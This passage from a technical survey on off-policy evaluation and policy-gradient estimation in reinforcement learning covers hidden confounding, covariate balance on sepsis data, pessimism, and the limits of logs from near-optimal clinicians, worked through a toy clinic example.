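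The application is a ride-hailing company that decides whether to offer a customer a discount programme. Staff sometimes override the automated system during storms or concerts, and the data do not record these events. The mediator is the final discount on the ride, which also depends on the company's other promotions. In a simulation with a hidden confounder, the bias of a standard estimator that ignored the confounder did not shrink as the number of trajectories grew, while the bias of the mediator-based estimator went to zero.

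For sepsis, the obvious mediator is the dose a patient receives after a doctor's order. The order may well affect the patient only through this dose. But a nurse who adjusts the drip also sees the patient, so the hidden factor probably affects the dose as well.

An *instrument* is a variable that changes which action people take but has no other connection with the outcome. The survey describes a study of newborns in which hidden signs of severity influence both admission to intensive care and later health. The instrument is the travel time to a specialist hospital. It changes the chance of admission, and the analyst has to assume that it affects the baby's health in no other way. With two actions and a yes-or-no instrument, the estimated effect of the action is

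$$\frac{\text{difference in average outcome between the two values of the instrument}}{\text{difference in the share of people who get the action}} .$$

The method in the survey applies this formula at each state to estimate the transitions, then uses the ordinary recursion. It assumes that the hidden factor shifts the next state by the same amount whichever action is taken. That assumption fails in the clinic, where the second treatment helps the ill and harms the well. Suppose a randomly sent reminder raises the doctors' chance of treating well patients from 0.1 to 0.3 and does not change how they treat the ill. The formula then gives an effect of −10 points, which is correct for the patients whose treatment the reminder changed. But the average effect over all patients who had a first treatment is +6 points, so an analyst who used −10 for everyone would wrongly conclude that "always treat"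 is worse than "treat first and never again".

When the log has no mediator or instrument, it may still contain noisy signs of the hidden factor, and an analyst can use these *proxies* in the same way as the sounds in the tiger problem of the last section. The survey reports a test on simulated sepsis patients in which the doctor always knows whether a patient has diabetes, but the log only partly records it. Using earlier and current clinical measurements as proxies, the method ranked the candidate policies correctly in 82% to 100% of the cases where estimators that ignored the hidden factor failed. As with the tiger, the proxies must be informative enough, which is hard to check without observing the hidden factor.

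### Known randomisation

The most secure defence against hidden confounding is to know how the logged actions were chosen. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a log has no hidden confounding if the policy that produced it used only recorded variables, even if hidden factors still affect the outcomes. The randomised mobile-health trials in the first section meet this condition.

Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems at technology companies often depend on features that nobody logs. An organisation can avoid this problem by storing the probability of each action when the system draws it. Suppose the clinic had randomised its second treatments with the doctors' usual probabilities, and had logged those probabilities but not the illness. The analyst could then compute the same weights as in the second section, and the weighted recovery rate for "always treat" would be 0.72.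 The stored probabilities would also identify the ill patients, since only they had a 0.9 chance of treatment, so the analyst could estimate the value of "treat only the ill" too.

Intensive-care doctors do not draw doses at random, so sepsis logs do not contain the probability of each dose. The analyst has to estimate it from the recorded variables with a *propensity model*.

### Checking the sepsis data for balance

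Epidemiologists often check a propensity model by *covariate balance*. They weight patients by the inverse of the model's probabilities, then compare the recorded characteristics of those who received different treatments. In the clinic with illness recorded, 86% of the patients treated at both visits are ill, compared with 7% of those treated only at the first. After correct weighting, 40% of each group is ill. If the analyst's model had ignored illness, the gap would remain and reveal the mistake.

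*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the sepsis problem in the form that Komorowski and co-authors introduced. The data run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps, so a patient has at most 18 decisions. Each decision combines one of five dose levels of fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, giving 25 options, and the outcome is death within 90 days. Komorowski and co-authors sorted patients into a limited number of discrete states, while most later studies describe each patient by continuous measurements. None of those later studies had used a propensity model in its evaluation, so Spear and colleagues built their own with boosted decision trees.

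On test data, weighting by the model improved balance for about the first two steps. After that, the weighted groups were no more alike than the unweighted ones. With fluids as the only treatment, and so five actions instead of 25, the improvement lasted about four steps. Cutting the trajectories to at most two, five, eight or 13 steps extended the improvement by one step at best. At long horizons the weights grew so large that their variances exceeded the largest number the computer could store.

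The standard remedies, clipping and self-normalising the weights, made the results misleading. Both seemed to improve balance over the whole trajectory, but the improvement was an artifact of how the weights are calculated. After many steps, every patient's probability falls below the clipping threshold, so all patients get the same weight and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. Self-normalising has a similar problem because hardly any two patients share a long sequence of doses, and the weight cancels when a group contains only one patient.

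Spear and colleagues give two possible explanations for these results. The existing sepsis studies may suffer from hidden confounding or a wrong propensity model, or the balance check may be too noisy at long horizons to show whether they do. They conclude that in either case, nobody can call the studies statistically robust.

Some of the evidence favours the explanation that the check was noisy. Training data cut to the size of the test data stayed balanced no longer than the test data did. The number of possible dose sequences also fits this explanation. There are $25^2=625$ sequences after two steps with all the actions, and $5^4=625$ after four steps with fluids only, so balance was lost at about the same number of groups in both. The comparison is imperfect because the propensity model also predicted fluid doses better than combinations.

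The check is weaker evidence about hidden confounding than Spear and colleagues suggest. They argue that a failed check can reveal a missing variable, but a model that correctly predicts actions from the recorded variables will balance those variables whether or not a hidden one exists. Without its illness column, the clinic's log would pass the check, and the estimate for "always treat" would still be 0.63.

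The check can also fail when nothing is wrong, because it requires patients with different dose sequences to have matching later measurements, and earlier doses change those measurements. In the original clinic, with illness recorded and correct weights, 40% of the "treat, treat" group are ill at the second visit, against 60% of the "don't treat, treat" group, because of the first treatment. Comparing only sequences with the same earlier actions would avoid the problem, since 40% of the "treat, treat" group and 40% of the "treat, don't treat" group are ill.

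## Gradients of the estimated value

Each estimate so far gives the value of one policy that the analyst chose in advance. The clinic has only eight deterministic policies, so an analyst can estimate the value of each and pick the one with the highest estimate. A policy for intensive care may be a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can try every setting. The usual approach is instead *gradient ascent*. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and value $V(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla V(\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of the value with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The program estimates the gradient, takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

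A gradient can also be useful by itself. A hospital that would never adopt a whole new protocol may agree to treat slightly more patients of one kind, and the derivative gives an estimate of the effect of that change.

### Three ways to get a gradient from a log

The *score-function* method starts from the weighted average $V(\theta)=\mathbb E_\mu[WG]$. The parameters appear only in the numerator of the importance weight $W$, which is a product of action probabilities. The derivative of a product is the product times the sum of the derivatives of the logarithms, so

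$$\nabla V(\theta)=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[W\,G\sum_{t=1}^H g_t\Big],\qquad g_t=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid h_t).$$

Statisticians call $g_t$ the *score*. For a single parameter, it is positive if raising the parameter makes the logged action more likely. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, identify this formula as the off-policy version of REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. A better version multiplies each reward only by the ratios and scores of the decisions that came before it:

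$$\nabla V(\theta)=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^H W_tR_t\sum_{k\le t}g_k\Big].$$

If the logging probabilities are known, both versions are unbiased, but they inherit the variance of the weights.

The second method differentiates through a fitted model. Suppose the model gives the next state as a function $f(s,a,z)$ of the state, the action and some random noise $z$. The analyst simulates a trajectory, holds its noise fixed and applies the chain rule from one step to the next. In a test problem that Kallus and Uehara use, the state starts at 0, the next state is $a-s$, the reward is $-s^2$, and the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\theta s$ and standard deviation 0.2. The next state is then $(\theta-1)S_t+0.2z_t$, which gives

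$$\frac{dS_{t+1}}{d\theta}=S_t+(\theta-1)\frac{dS_t}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{dG}{d\theta}=-2\sum_t S_t\frac{dS_t}{d\theta}.$$

At $\theta=1$, the best policy, every state is fresh noise unrelated to the previous one, so the derivative averages zero. In the clinic, illness and treatment are yes-or-no, so a simulated patient's path jumps as the policy changes and the chain rule doesn't apply. The analyst can instead differentiate the model's formula for the value, or use the score function on simulated patients without weighting them.

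The third method uses Q-values. Given the history, the score averages zero, because the action probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0.$$

Rewards from before decision $t$ therefore contribute nothing to the term with $g_t$, and the later rewards average to the Q-value. This gives the *policy-gradient theorem*, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Sutton and co-authors:

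$$\nabla V(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_\mu\big[W_t\,g_t\,Q_t(h_t,A_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\,Q_t(h_t,a)\Big].$$

After fitting the Q-values by regression, the analyst still needs to know how often the candidate policy would reach each state. A common shortcut, from a 2012 paper by Degris and co-authors, corrects only for the current action and leaves the states at their logged frequencies. In the clinic, a policy that never gives the first treatment would leave 60% of patients ill at the second visit, so the derivative for treating the ill is $0.6\times0.3=0.18$. The shortcut uses the logged 42% and gives 0.126. Kallus and Uehara point out that this bias does not shrink with more data. Gradient ascent may still reach the best policy if every state has its own parameters, because the wrong frequencies change the size of each derivative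 but not its sign. If many states share a parameter, the wrong frequencies distort the trade-off between them.

We can compare the methods on a policy that gives everyone the first treatment and otherwise follows the doctors. The derivative of its value with respect to the probability of treating well patients at the second visit is $0.6\times(0.8-0.9)=-0.06$. The equal-effect model from the third section, which estimates a gain of 6 points for everyone, gives $0.6\times0.06=+0.036$. The sign is wrong whether the analyst differentiates the model or uses its Q-values, and more data doesn't correct it. The weighted score has the right mean, but with 1,000 patients its standard error is 0.077, larger than the magnitude of the derivative. Subtracting the average recovery rate of patients in the same state from each return cuts the standard error to 0.034 without adding bias, because the score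 averages zero.

### At the logging policy, every weight is one

If $\pi_\theta$ is the logging policy itself, each ratio $\pi_\theta(A_t\mid h_t)/\mu(A_t\mid h_t)$ equals one, and so does every product of ratios, however long the horizon. States already appear in the log with the right frequencies. The Q-values can be estimated without recursion by regressing the recorded returns on the history and action, because those returns came from $\pi_\theta$.

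In the clinic, the doctors' policy has three parameters, the probabilities of treating new, ill and well patients. The table shows the derivative for each and the gain it predicts from moving that probability to its best value.

| Probability of treating | Doctors | Derivative | Best value | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | 0.9 | $0.762-0.698=0.064$ | 1 | 0.0064 |
| Ill patients, second visit | 0.9 | $0.42\times0.30=0.126$ | 1 | 0.0126 |
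| Well patients, second visit | 0.1 | $0.58\times(-0.10)=-0.058$ | 0 | 0.0058 |

The predicted gains add up to 0.0248, and the true gain is $0.78-0.7556=0.0244$. The difference comes from interactions between the changes. If everyone gets the first treatment, fewer patients fall ill, so treating all the ill helps fewer people than it would under the doctors' policy, where the derivatives are taken. The predictions are less accurate for policies further from the doctors'. For the worst policy, which skips the first treatment and then treats only the well, the predicted value is 0.532 and the true value is 0.50.

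This kind of prediction is a first-order Taylor expansion, and researchers use it for experiments in which one treatment changes the conditions for the next. On a ride-hailing platform, for example, a discount that attracts one rider leaves fewer drivers for others. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022) proposes comparing the Q-values of treating and not treating under the randomised policy that ran. The bias is of second order, and the variance can be exponentially smaller than that of any unbiased estimator. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a case study at the video platform Douyin, explains that the ordinary comparison of average outcomes is the zeroth-order term of the expansion and the Q-value comparison adds the first-order term. Higher-order terms would reduce the bias further but increase the variance. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity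 via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) shows that when the experiment treats each unit with probability one half, the gradient is exactly the average difference in Q-values. All the bias is then Taylor error, which may be large because treating everyone is far from treating half.

*Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, from April 2026, estimates the derivative itself in observational data. The analyst specifies a small change to the logging policy, such as raising every dose slightly. Let $k_t$ be the relative rate at which this change raises the probability of the logged action, and $G_t$ the return from decision $t$ onwards. If logged doses are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $k_t=(A_t-m)/v$. Without discounting, there are two expressions for the effect:

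$$\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_\mu[k_t\,G_t]=\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial a}(h_t,A_t)\Big].$$

A doubly robust estimator combines them by averaging $\partial\hat Q_t/\partial a+\hat k_t(G_t-\hat Q_t)$ over the log and summing over decisions. It requires sequential ignorability but no Markov state. Each decision has a single weight $k_t$ instead of a product of weights, and if these weights stay bounded, the variance grows at most like $H^3$. This is roughly because a sum of $H$ mean-zero scores has variance of order $H$, and the squared return contributes a factor of up to $H^2$.

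The paper's first simulation has a hidden regime that affects rewards and future measurements, so the recorded variables are not a Markov state. With ten decisions and ten measurements per decision, 1,000 repetitions gave these results:

| Estimator | Error, 1,000 trajectories | Intervals containing the truth | Error, 2,000 trajectories | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-values only | 5.96 | 0% | 2.99 | 0.1% |
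| Weights only | 2.43 | 68% | 1.69 | 71% |
| Doubly robust | 0.88 | 93% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Doubly robust, true weights | 0.81 | 96% | 0.58 | 94% |

Using estimated weights instead of known ones barely increased the error. The error still rose with the horizon in further runs of up to 30 decisions, partly because the regressions must handle a longer history.

### Efficient gradients away from the logging policy

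After a few steps of ascent, the candidate no longer matches the logging policy, and the estimate needs importance weights again. Kallus and Uehara prove that if the process may depend on the whole history, the lowest possible variance for the gradient then generally grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does for the value. In a Markov process, the mean squared error can be as low as order $H^4/n$, compared with $H^2/n$ for the value. The power is higher because the gradient pairs every reward with the score of every earlier decision, which makes about $H^2/2$ pairs, and the squared error grows like the square of that number.

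Their estimator reaches this limit. One way to understand it is to start from the doubly robust score with marginal ratios $w_t$, which we can rearrange as

$$\sum_{t=1}^H\big[w_t(R_t-Q_t)+w_{t-1}V_t\big],\qquad w_0=1,$$

and differentiate it by the product rule:

$$\sum_{t=1}^H\big[\nabla w_t\,(R_t-Q_t)-w_t\nabla Q_t+\nabla w_{t-1}\,V_t+w_{t-1}\nabla V_t\big].$$

The analyst has to estimate the ratios, the Q-values and the gradients of both. Kallus and Uehara estimate the gradient of the Q-values with a backward chain of regressions, similar to fitted Q-evaluation, and the gradient of the ratios with a forward chain. The estimate converges to the true gradient if at least one of three pairs is correct: the ratios and their gradients, the Q-values and their gradients, or the ratios and the Q-values. In the last case, the errors in the two gradients average out. Correct gradients alone are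 not enough, because calculating $\nabla V_t$ also requires the Q-values.

The experiment tested the estimator on the problem with reward $-s^2$, using 50 decisions and 800 to 6,400 trajectories. The estimator had a lower error than the weighted score and the weighted Q-value formula, and it still converged after noise was added to two of its four inputs. The logging policy used $\theta=0.8$, which has a value of about −2.04, while the best policy has −1.96. The log is therefore near-optimal, and the weights are fairly mild.

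Another difficulty arises when the action is a continuous dose and the candidate policy gives one exact dose in each state, as the best policy generally does. The chance that the log contains exactly that dose is zero, so the ratio of probabilities does not exist. Kallus and Uehara's *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (also 2020) instead uses logged doses within about $b$ of the recommended one. The resulting gradient estimate has a bias of order $b^2$ and a variance of order $1/(nb^3)$. Choosing $b\approx n^{-1/7}$ minimizes the mean squared error, which is then of order $n^{-4/7}$. Ignoring constants, the typical error with 10,000 trajectories is 0.07, compared with 0.01 at the usual rate. The $n^{-4/7}$ rate does not depend on the horizon $H$ because the method uses marginal ratios. Requiring every dose in a trajectory to be close would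 give a mean squared error of order $n^{-4/(H+6)}$, and the typical error for 20 decisions would be about 0.5.

The alternative is to differentiate the fitted Q-value with respect to the dose and apply the chain rule. This doesn't require data at nearby doses, but a fitted curve can be close to the true curve everywhere and still have the wrong slope. In a simulation with 20 decisions and 200 to 800 trajectories, the smoothing estimator had by far the lowest error and led to the best final policy.

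Huang and Jiang (2024), in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, avoid Q-values altogether. If the reward depends on the state, the value is the sum over states of how often the policy visits each one, $d_t(s)$, times its reward. The gradient then needs only $\nabla\log d_t$, which satisfies a forward recursion:

$$\nabla\log d_{t+1}(s')=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)+\nabla\log d_t(S_t)\mid S_{t+1}=s'\big].$$

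This is a regression of the accumulated score on the state that followed. Under the doctors' policy, 86% of the ill patients had received the first treatment. The score for the first-treatment probability is $1/0.9$ for treated patients and $-10$ for untreated ones, so it averages $-0.476$ among the ill. Multiplying by the 42% who are ill gives $-0.2$, which is correct because the first treatment lowers the chance of illness from 0.6 to 0.4. The method also works for goals other than expected returns, such as visiting states as evenly as possible. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

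### Small gradients near the optimum

Suppose the logging policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value $V^*$, and that $V$ is *L-smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A smooth function cannot fall far below its tangent:

$$V(\theta')\ \ge\ V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\tfrac L2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

For a step of $\nabla V(\theta)/L$, the right-hand side is $V(\theta)+\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2/(2L)$. No policy has a value above $V^*$, so

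$$\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2\le 2L\,\big(V^*-V(\theta)\big)\le 2L\varepsilon .$$

The argument requires the step to lead to another valid policy. It fails for the clinic's three probabilities, because the best policy has all of them at 0 or 1 and the step would go past those limits. This is why derivatives such as 0.126 do not shrink to zero as the doctors approach the best policy. Most programs instead use parameters without limits, such as the log-odds of each action. The derivative with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative with respect to the probability, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for all three of the doctors' probabilities. The three derivatives become 0.0058, 0.0113 and −0.0052, and the gradient has length 0.014. With $L$ at most about 0.021 and $\varepsilon=0.0244$, the bound on this length is 0.032.

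A bad policy can have an even smaller gradient than a near-optimal one, so a small gradient doesn't show that a policy is close to the best. Suppose the clinic follows its worst policy with probability 0.999 at each choice. The value is 0.50, but $p(1-p)$ is now about 0.001, so the gradient has length 0.0002, about 65 times smaller than under the doctors' policy.

Gradients can also vanish because the policy rarely reaches the states that matter. If the earlier state that takes 20 particular yes-or-no choices to reach holds the only reward, worth 1, a policy that picks at random has a value of about one in a million. The derivative with respect to the probability of each correct choice is about two in a million, although the best value is 1. Huang and Jiang prove that a small gradient guarantees a near-optimal policy if the policy class is rich enough and the starting states cover the states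 that the best policy visits. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the worst coverage ratio. An analyst who can collect data can choose varied starting states, but with a fixed log, the guarantee needs data that cover every policy.

### How ascent exploits estimation error

An estimated value is the true value plus an error, $\hat V=V+e$, so ascent follows $\nabla V+\nabla e$. Near the optimum $\nabla V$ is small, and the error can determine the direction. Kallus and Uehara's guarantee for ascent has the same two parts. After $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the average squared gradient is at most

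$$\frac{4\,(V^*-V(\theta_1))}{\alpha T}+\frac3T\sum_{t=1}^T\|\text{error of the estimated gradient at step }t\|^2 .$$

If gradient ascent starts at a near-optimal logging policy, the first part is small from the outset, and the estimation error remains. More steps reduce only the first part.

In the clinic, an analyst with 1,000 patients might estimate the derivative for the first treatment by comparing the recovery rates of the 900 treated and 100 untreated patients. The true derivative is 0.064 and the estimate's standard error is 0.048, so the estimate is negative in about one log in eleven. Gradient ascent would then lower the probability of giving the first treatment. If the clinic could collect new data after each step, it would soon discover the mistake. With a fixed log, later estimates rely on the same 100 untreated patients, so later steps tend to repeat the error. If the final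 policy never gave the first treatment but was otherwise optimal, its value would be 0.72, below the doctors' 0.7556.

With a wrong model, this happens in every log. One ascent starts from the policy that treats everyone at the first visit and follows the doctors' policy at the second, which has a value of 0.762. The gradient under the equal-effect model favors treating more of both the ill and the well. Ascent ends at "always treat", where the model's estimate has risen to 0.797 and the true value has fallen to 0.72.

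*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with small prediction errors can still reverse the true ranking of policies. The errors also compound when the Q-values come from Bellman's recursion. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes *iterative error exploitation*, a cycle in which each improvement step tends to choose overestimated actions and the next evaluation step spreads the overestimates to earlier states. Because every round uses the same data, the overestimates persist, and in that paper's gridworld example one step of improvement often beats several.

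### Pessimism

One remedy is to keep the policy close to actions that the log supports. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), a program can either restrict the policy directly or lower the estimated values of unsupported actions. *Pessimism* is the second approach, and a short argument explains why it works. Suppose $\tilde V(\pi)$ is an estimate that never exceeds the true value of any policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate. Then, for the best policy $\pi^*$,

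$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde V(\pi^*)=V(\pi^*)-\big[V(\pi^*)-\tilde V(\pi^*)\big].$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the best policy. The log therefore only has to cover the best policy's actions. A near-optimal logging policy usually helps, because it mostly takes those actions. In the clinic, 81% of patients receive exactly the best treatment.

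Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, turn this idea into an algorithm for treatment rules that use the patient's whole history:

1. Fit a model of the next state at each decision, given the history and action.
2. For every history and action, compute a bound $\Gamma$ on the distance between the fitted and true distributions of the next state. With a linear model, $\Gamma$ works like the standard error of a regression prediction and is large for combinations that are rare in the log.
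3. Subtract $c\,\Gamma$ from the predicted reward, where $c$ sets the degree of pessimism.
4. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. Estimate its Q-values in the penalised model by simulation, multiply each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and repeat.

In the earlier example of the clinic whose doctors always treat the ill, the equal-effect model gives "treat first and never again" a value of 0.82 and "treat first, then only the ill" a value of 0.78. The first policy leaves 40% of patients ill and untreated, so a penalty above 0.1 for each of them lowers its estimate below 0.78, and the program chooses the second policy, which is the right one.

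Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of the final policy, which many earlier analyses did not do. For linear transitions, the part of the loss due to limited data is of order $H^2\sqrt{\log n/n}$. They prove that no method can do better than order $H^2/\sqrt n$ in the worst case. Keeping the loss to at most $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

Their simulation has three decisions with two actions each. The logging policy takes the best action with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55, and the logs contain 50 to 20,000 trajectories. When the probability was 0.95, every positive penalty they tried did better than no penalty at every sample size. In a log of 200 trajectories from this policy, only about ten show the worse action at each decision, so the model is fitted to little data on that action. When the probability was 0.55, small penalties or none did best,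 and large ones made the policy too cautious. When it was 0.75 and the log had 200 trajectories, $c=50$ did best, ahead of both $c=0$ and $c=100$. The differences faded as the logs grew, because $\Gamma$ shrinks with more data. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the logging policy and the size of the log. POLAR also beat five other methods in small samples, though an ordinary backward Q-regression caught up at 100,000 trajectories.

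Huang and Jiang build pessimism into the gradient. They cap the candidate policy's visit frequency for each state at a fixed multiple of that state's frequency in the log, so visits beyond the cap add no reward. With non-negative rewards, this steers the policy away from actions the log does not support. The derivative of a hard cap jumps from one to zero at the threshold, so even nearly perfect frequency estimates can give a gradient with a large error. They therefore use a smooth cap. The capped gradient can also vanish for a policy far outside the log, because none of its visits count, so a small gradient can be misleading here too.

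Zhang and colleagues also applied POLAR to 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They used the first three decisions, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a reward based on an organ failure score. They trained on half of the patients, estimated the policies' values on the other half by importance weighting, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Penalties of $c=5$, 10 and 20 gave higher estimated values than no penalty, $c=20$ gave the highest, and $c=50$ did worse. POLAR's estimates were also higher than those of the four other methods they could run.

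These figures depend on estimated logging probabilities for 25 actions. In the check by Spear and colleagues from the last section, weights built from such probabilities balanced sepsis patients for only about two decisions. Choosing $c$ by the highest estimated value can also exploit errors in the noisy estimates, as ascent can. Zhang and colleagues recommend cross-validation for this choice, so that the program doesn't score a policy on that policy's own training patients. Cross-validation does not remove a bias that all the patients share, such as bias from a hidden confounder.

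## How far to trust Monte Carlo estimates from a near-optimal logging policy

The people whose decisions are logged are often good at their jobs. A logging policy is *near-optimal* if its value is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, and for the clinic's doctors $\varepsilon$ is 0.0244. How far an analyst can trust a logged-return estimate then depends mostly on whether it is for the logging policy itself, a policy that acts much like it, or one that acts quite differently.

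### The logging policy's own value

The plain average of the recorded returns is an unbiased estimate of the logging policy's value. It needs no weights, model, Markov state or ignorability assumption, because it involves only the logged actions. With 1,000 clinic patients, its standard error is 1.4 points. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) builds its estimator for other policies on this average and estimates only the difference from it. If several doctors with different habits produced the log, the average estimates the value of the mixture of their policies.

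We can't determine $\varepsilon$ from the average alone, however. A recovery rate of 75.6% could be almost the best possible or far below it. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, show how to estimate the best achievable value. Their method keeps the candidate Q-functions whose Bellman errors average roughly zero under each of many reweightings of the log, then takes the one with the lowest value at the starting state. That value converges to the best achievable one if the log covers the best policy and the analyst's classes of Q-functions and weights contain the right ones. Subtracting the log's average return then gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

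Chen and Jiang also construct a case where the method correctly estimates the best achievable value but returns a poor policy. To guarantee a good policy, they add the assumption that the best action in every state beats the second-best by a clear margin. It can therefore be easier to estimate how much improvement is possible than to find a policy that achieves it.

### Policies that act like the logging policy

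A logging policy with near-optimal value can still choose different actions from the best policy, and importance weights depend on those actions. Suppose the best policy is deterministic and the logging policy chooses the same action with probability 0.9 at each decision. Then $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of trajectories match the best policy throughout 20 decisions, and only 0.5% match throughout 50. Only matching trajectories get nonzero weight, and their weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the number of matches. In a log of 1,000 trajectories, that is about 122 for 20 decisions and 5 for 50.

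The logging policy can be near-optimal in both cases. If a departure from the rule costs 0.005 on average, the logging policy loses $50\times0.1\times0.005=0.025$ over 50 decisions, about as much as the clinic's doctors lose over two. For half of the 50-step trajectories to match the rule, the logging policy would have to agree with it on 98.6% of decisions. If the state is Markov, the analyst can pool steps across trajectories, which makes the shortage of matching data much less severe.

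### What a near-optimal log covers

For a policy $\pi$, the *coverage coefficient* $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ would produce the pair to how often the log contains it. A log has *single-policy coverage* if $C_\pi$ is moderate for one good policy, usually the best one, and *all-policy coverage* if it is moderate for every policy under consideration. In the guarantees that Jiang and Xie present for regression-based estimates, the error grows with the square root of $C_\pi/n$.

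The clinic's log covers the best policy well and some other policies badly:

| Situation and action | Share in the log | Share under the best policy | Highest share under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, treat | 0.900 | 1 | 1 |
| First visit, don't treat | 0.100 | 0 | 1 |
| Well at second visit, treat | 0.058 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Well at second visit, don't treat | 0.522 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ill at second visit, treat | 0.378 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
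| Ill at second visit, don't treat | 0.042 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best policy's coefficient is $0.6/0.522\approx1.15$. The largest coefficient, $0.6/0.042\approx14.3$, belongs to policies that skip the first treatment and then leave the ill untreated. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for every policy therefore takes about 12 times as many patients as guaranteeing it for the best one.

All-policy coverage may be impossible when there are many decisions. Jiang and Xie describe a process in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give about a million sequences, so the largest coefficient is at least a million under any logging policy.

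A near-optimal log always covers one good policy, the logging policy itself, whose coefficient is 1. A pessimistic program can do about as well as any policy the log covers, even if the log doesn't cover the best one. Apart from statistical error, its result should therefore be no worse than the logging policy, and so within $\varepsilon$ of the best. But a near-optimal log may not cover the best policy. If the doctors always chose a drug that was 0.01 worse than the best drug, $\varepsilon$ would be only 0.01, but the best policy's coefficient would be infinite.

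### Logged returns and the best Q-values

*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jelley, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) explains that averaging the returns that followed a given state and action in the log estimates the logging policy's Q-value, $Q^\mu$. To find the best action, an analyst needs $Q^*$, the expected return if all later decisions are optimal. If the logging policy is near-optimal, one might hope that $Q^\mu$ is close to $Q^*$.

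Take one state $s$ and action $a$, and let $p$ be the probability that a logged trajectory contains them at decision $t$, counting the first decision as $t=0$. Now imagine a policy that copies the logging policy until a trajectory contains this pair at decision $t$, and acts optimally from then on. It differs from the logging policy only on a share $p$ of trajectories. On those, the expected return from decision $t$ onwards rises from $Q^\mu_t(s,a)$ to $Q^*_t(s,a)$, and discounting multiplies the gain by $\gamma^t$. The imagined policy's value is therefore

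$$V(\mu)+\gamma^t\,p\,\big[Q^*_t(s,a)-Q^\mu_t(s,a)\big].$$

No policy has a value above $V^*$, and $V^*-V(\mu)\le\varepsilon$, so

$$0\;\le\;Q^*_t(s,a)-Q^\mu_t(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^t\,p}.$$

The guarantee is strong for common pairs and weak for rare ones. At the clinic's first visit, the logging policy treats with probability 0.9, so the gap for treating is at most $0.0244/0.9\approx0.027$. The true gap is $0.78-0.762=0.018$. Not treating has probability 0.1, so its bound is 0.244, although the true gap is only $0.72-0.698=0.022$. Near-optimality therefore gives little reason to trust the estimate for a rare action, though the estimate may still be good. More data would not remove the gap, because it is a bias.

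The bound is also weaker for later decisions. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, if half of all trajectories contain a pair at $t=50$, its gap is at most 0.066. If only 1% contain it, the bound is 3.3, which is useless when returns lie between 0 and 1. With continuous measurements, almost every state is unique, but the argument still works for a group of similar states, where $p$ is the group's probability and the bound applies to the average gap within the group. Over all the pairs in the log at decision $t$, the average gap is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^t$, so large errors can only occur on a small share of the data.

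Since no policy's Q-value exceeds $Q^*$, the bound also gives an upper limit on every candidate's Q-value. A candidate can still do much worse than the logging policy if it follows a good action with bad ones.

Some algorithms already use logged returns in this way. Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, replace part of the predicted future value in Bellman's recursion with the return that actually followed. If $h$ is the return recorded from the next step onwards and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, they change the reward and the discount factor to

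$$\tilde r=r+\gamma\lambda h,\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma(1-\lambda).$$

The method makes $\lambda$ larger on trajectories with higher returns, where the logging policy's value should be closer to the optimal value. Adding it to four existing algorithms improved the resulting policies by 9% on average over 27 datasets.

The datasets come from simulated robots, where a high return mostly reflects good actions. In medicine, a high return may reflect luck, since a patient can recover despite bad treatment. Trusting such trajectories more would make the treatment look better than it is. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that $\lambda$ depends only on the state.

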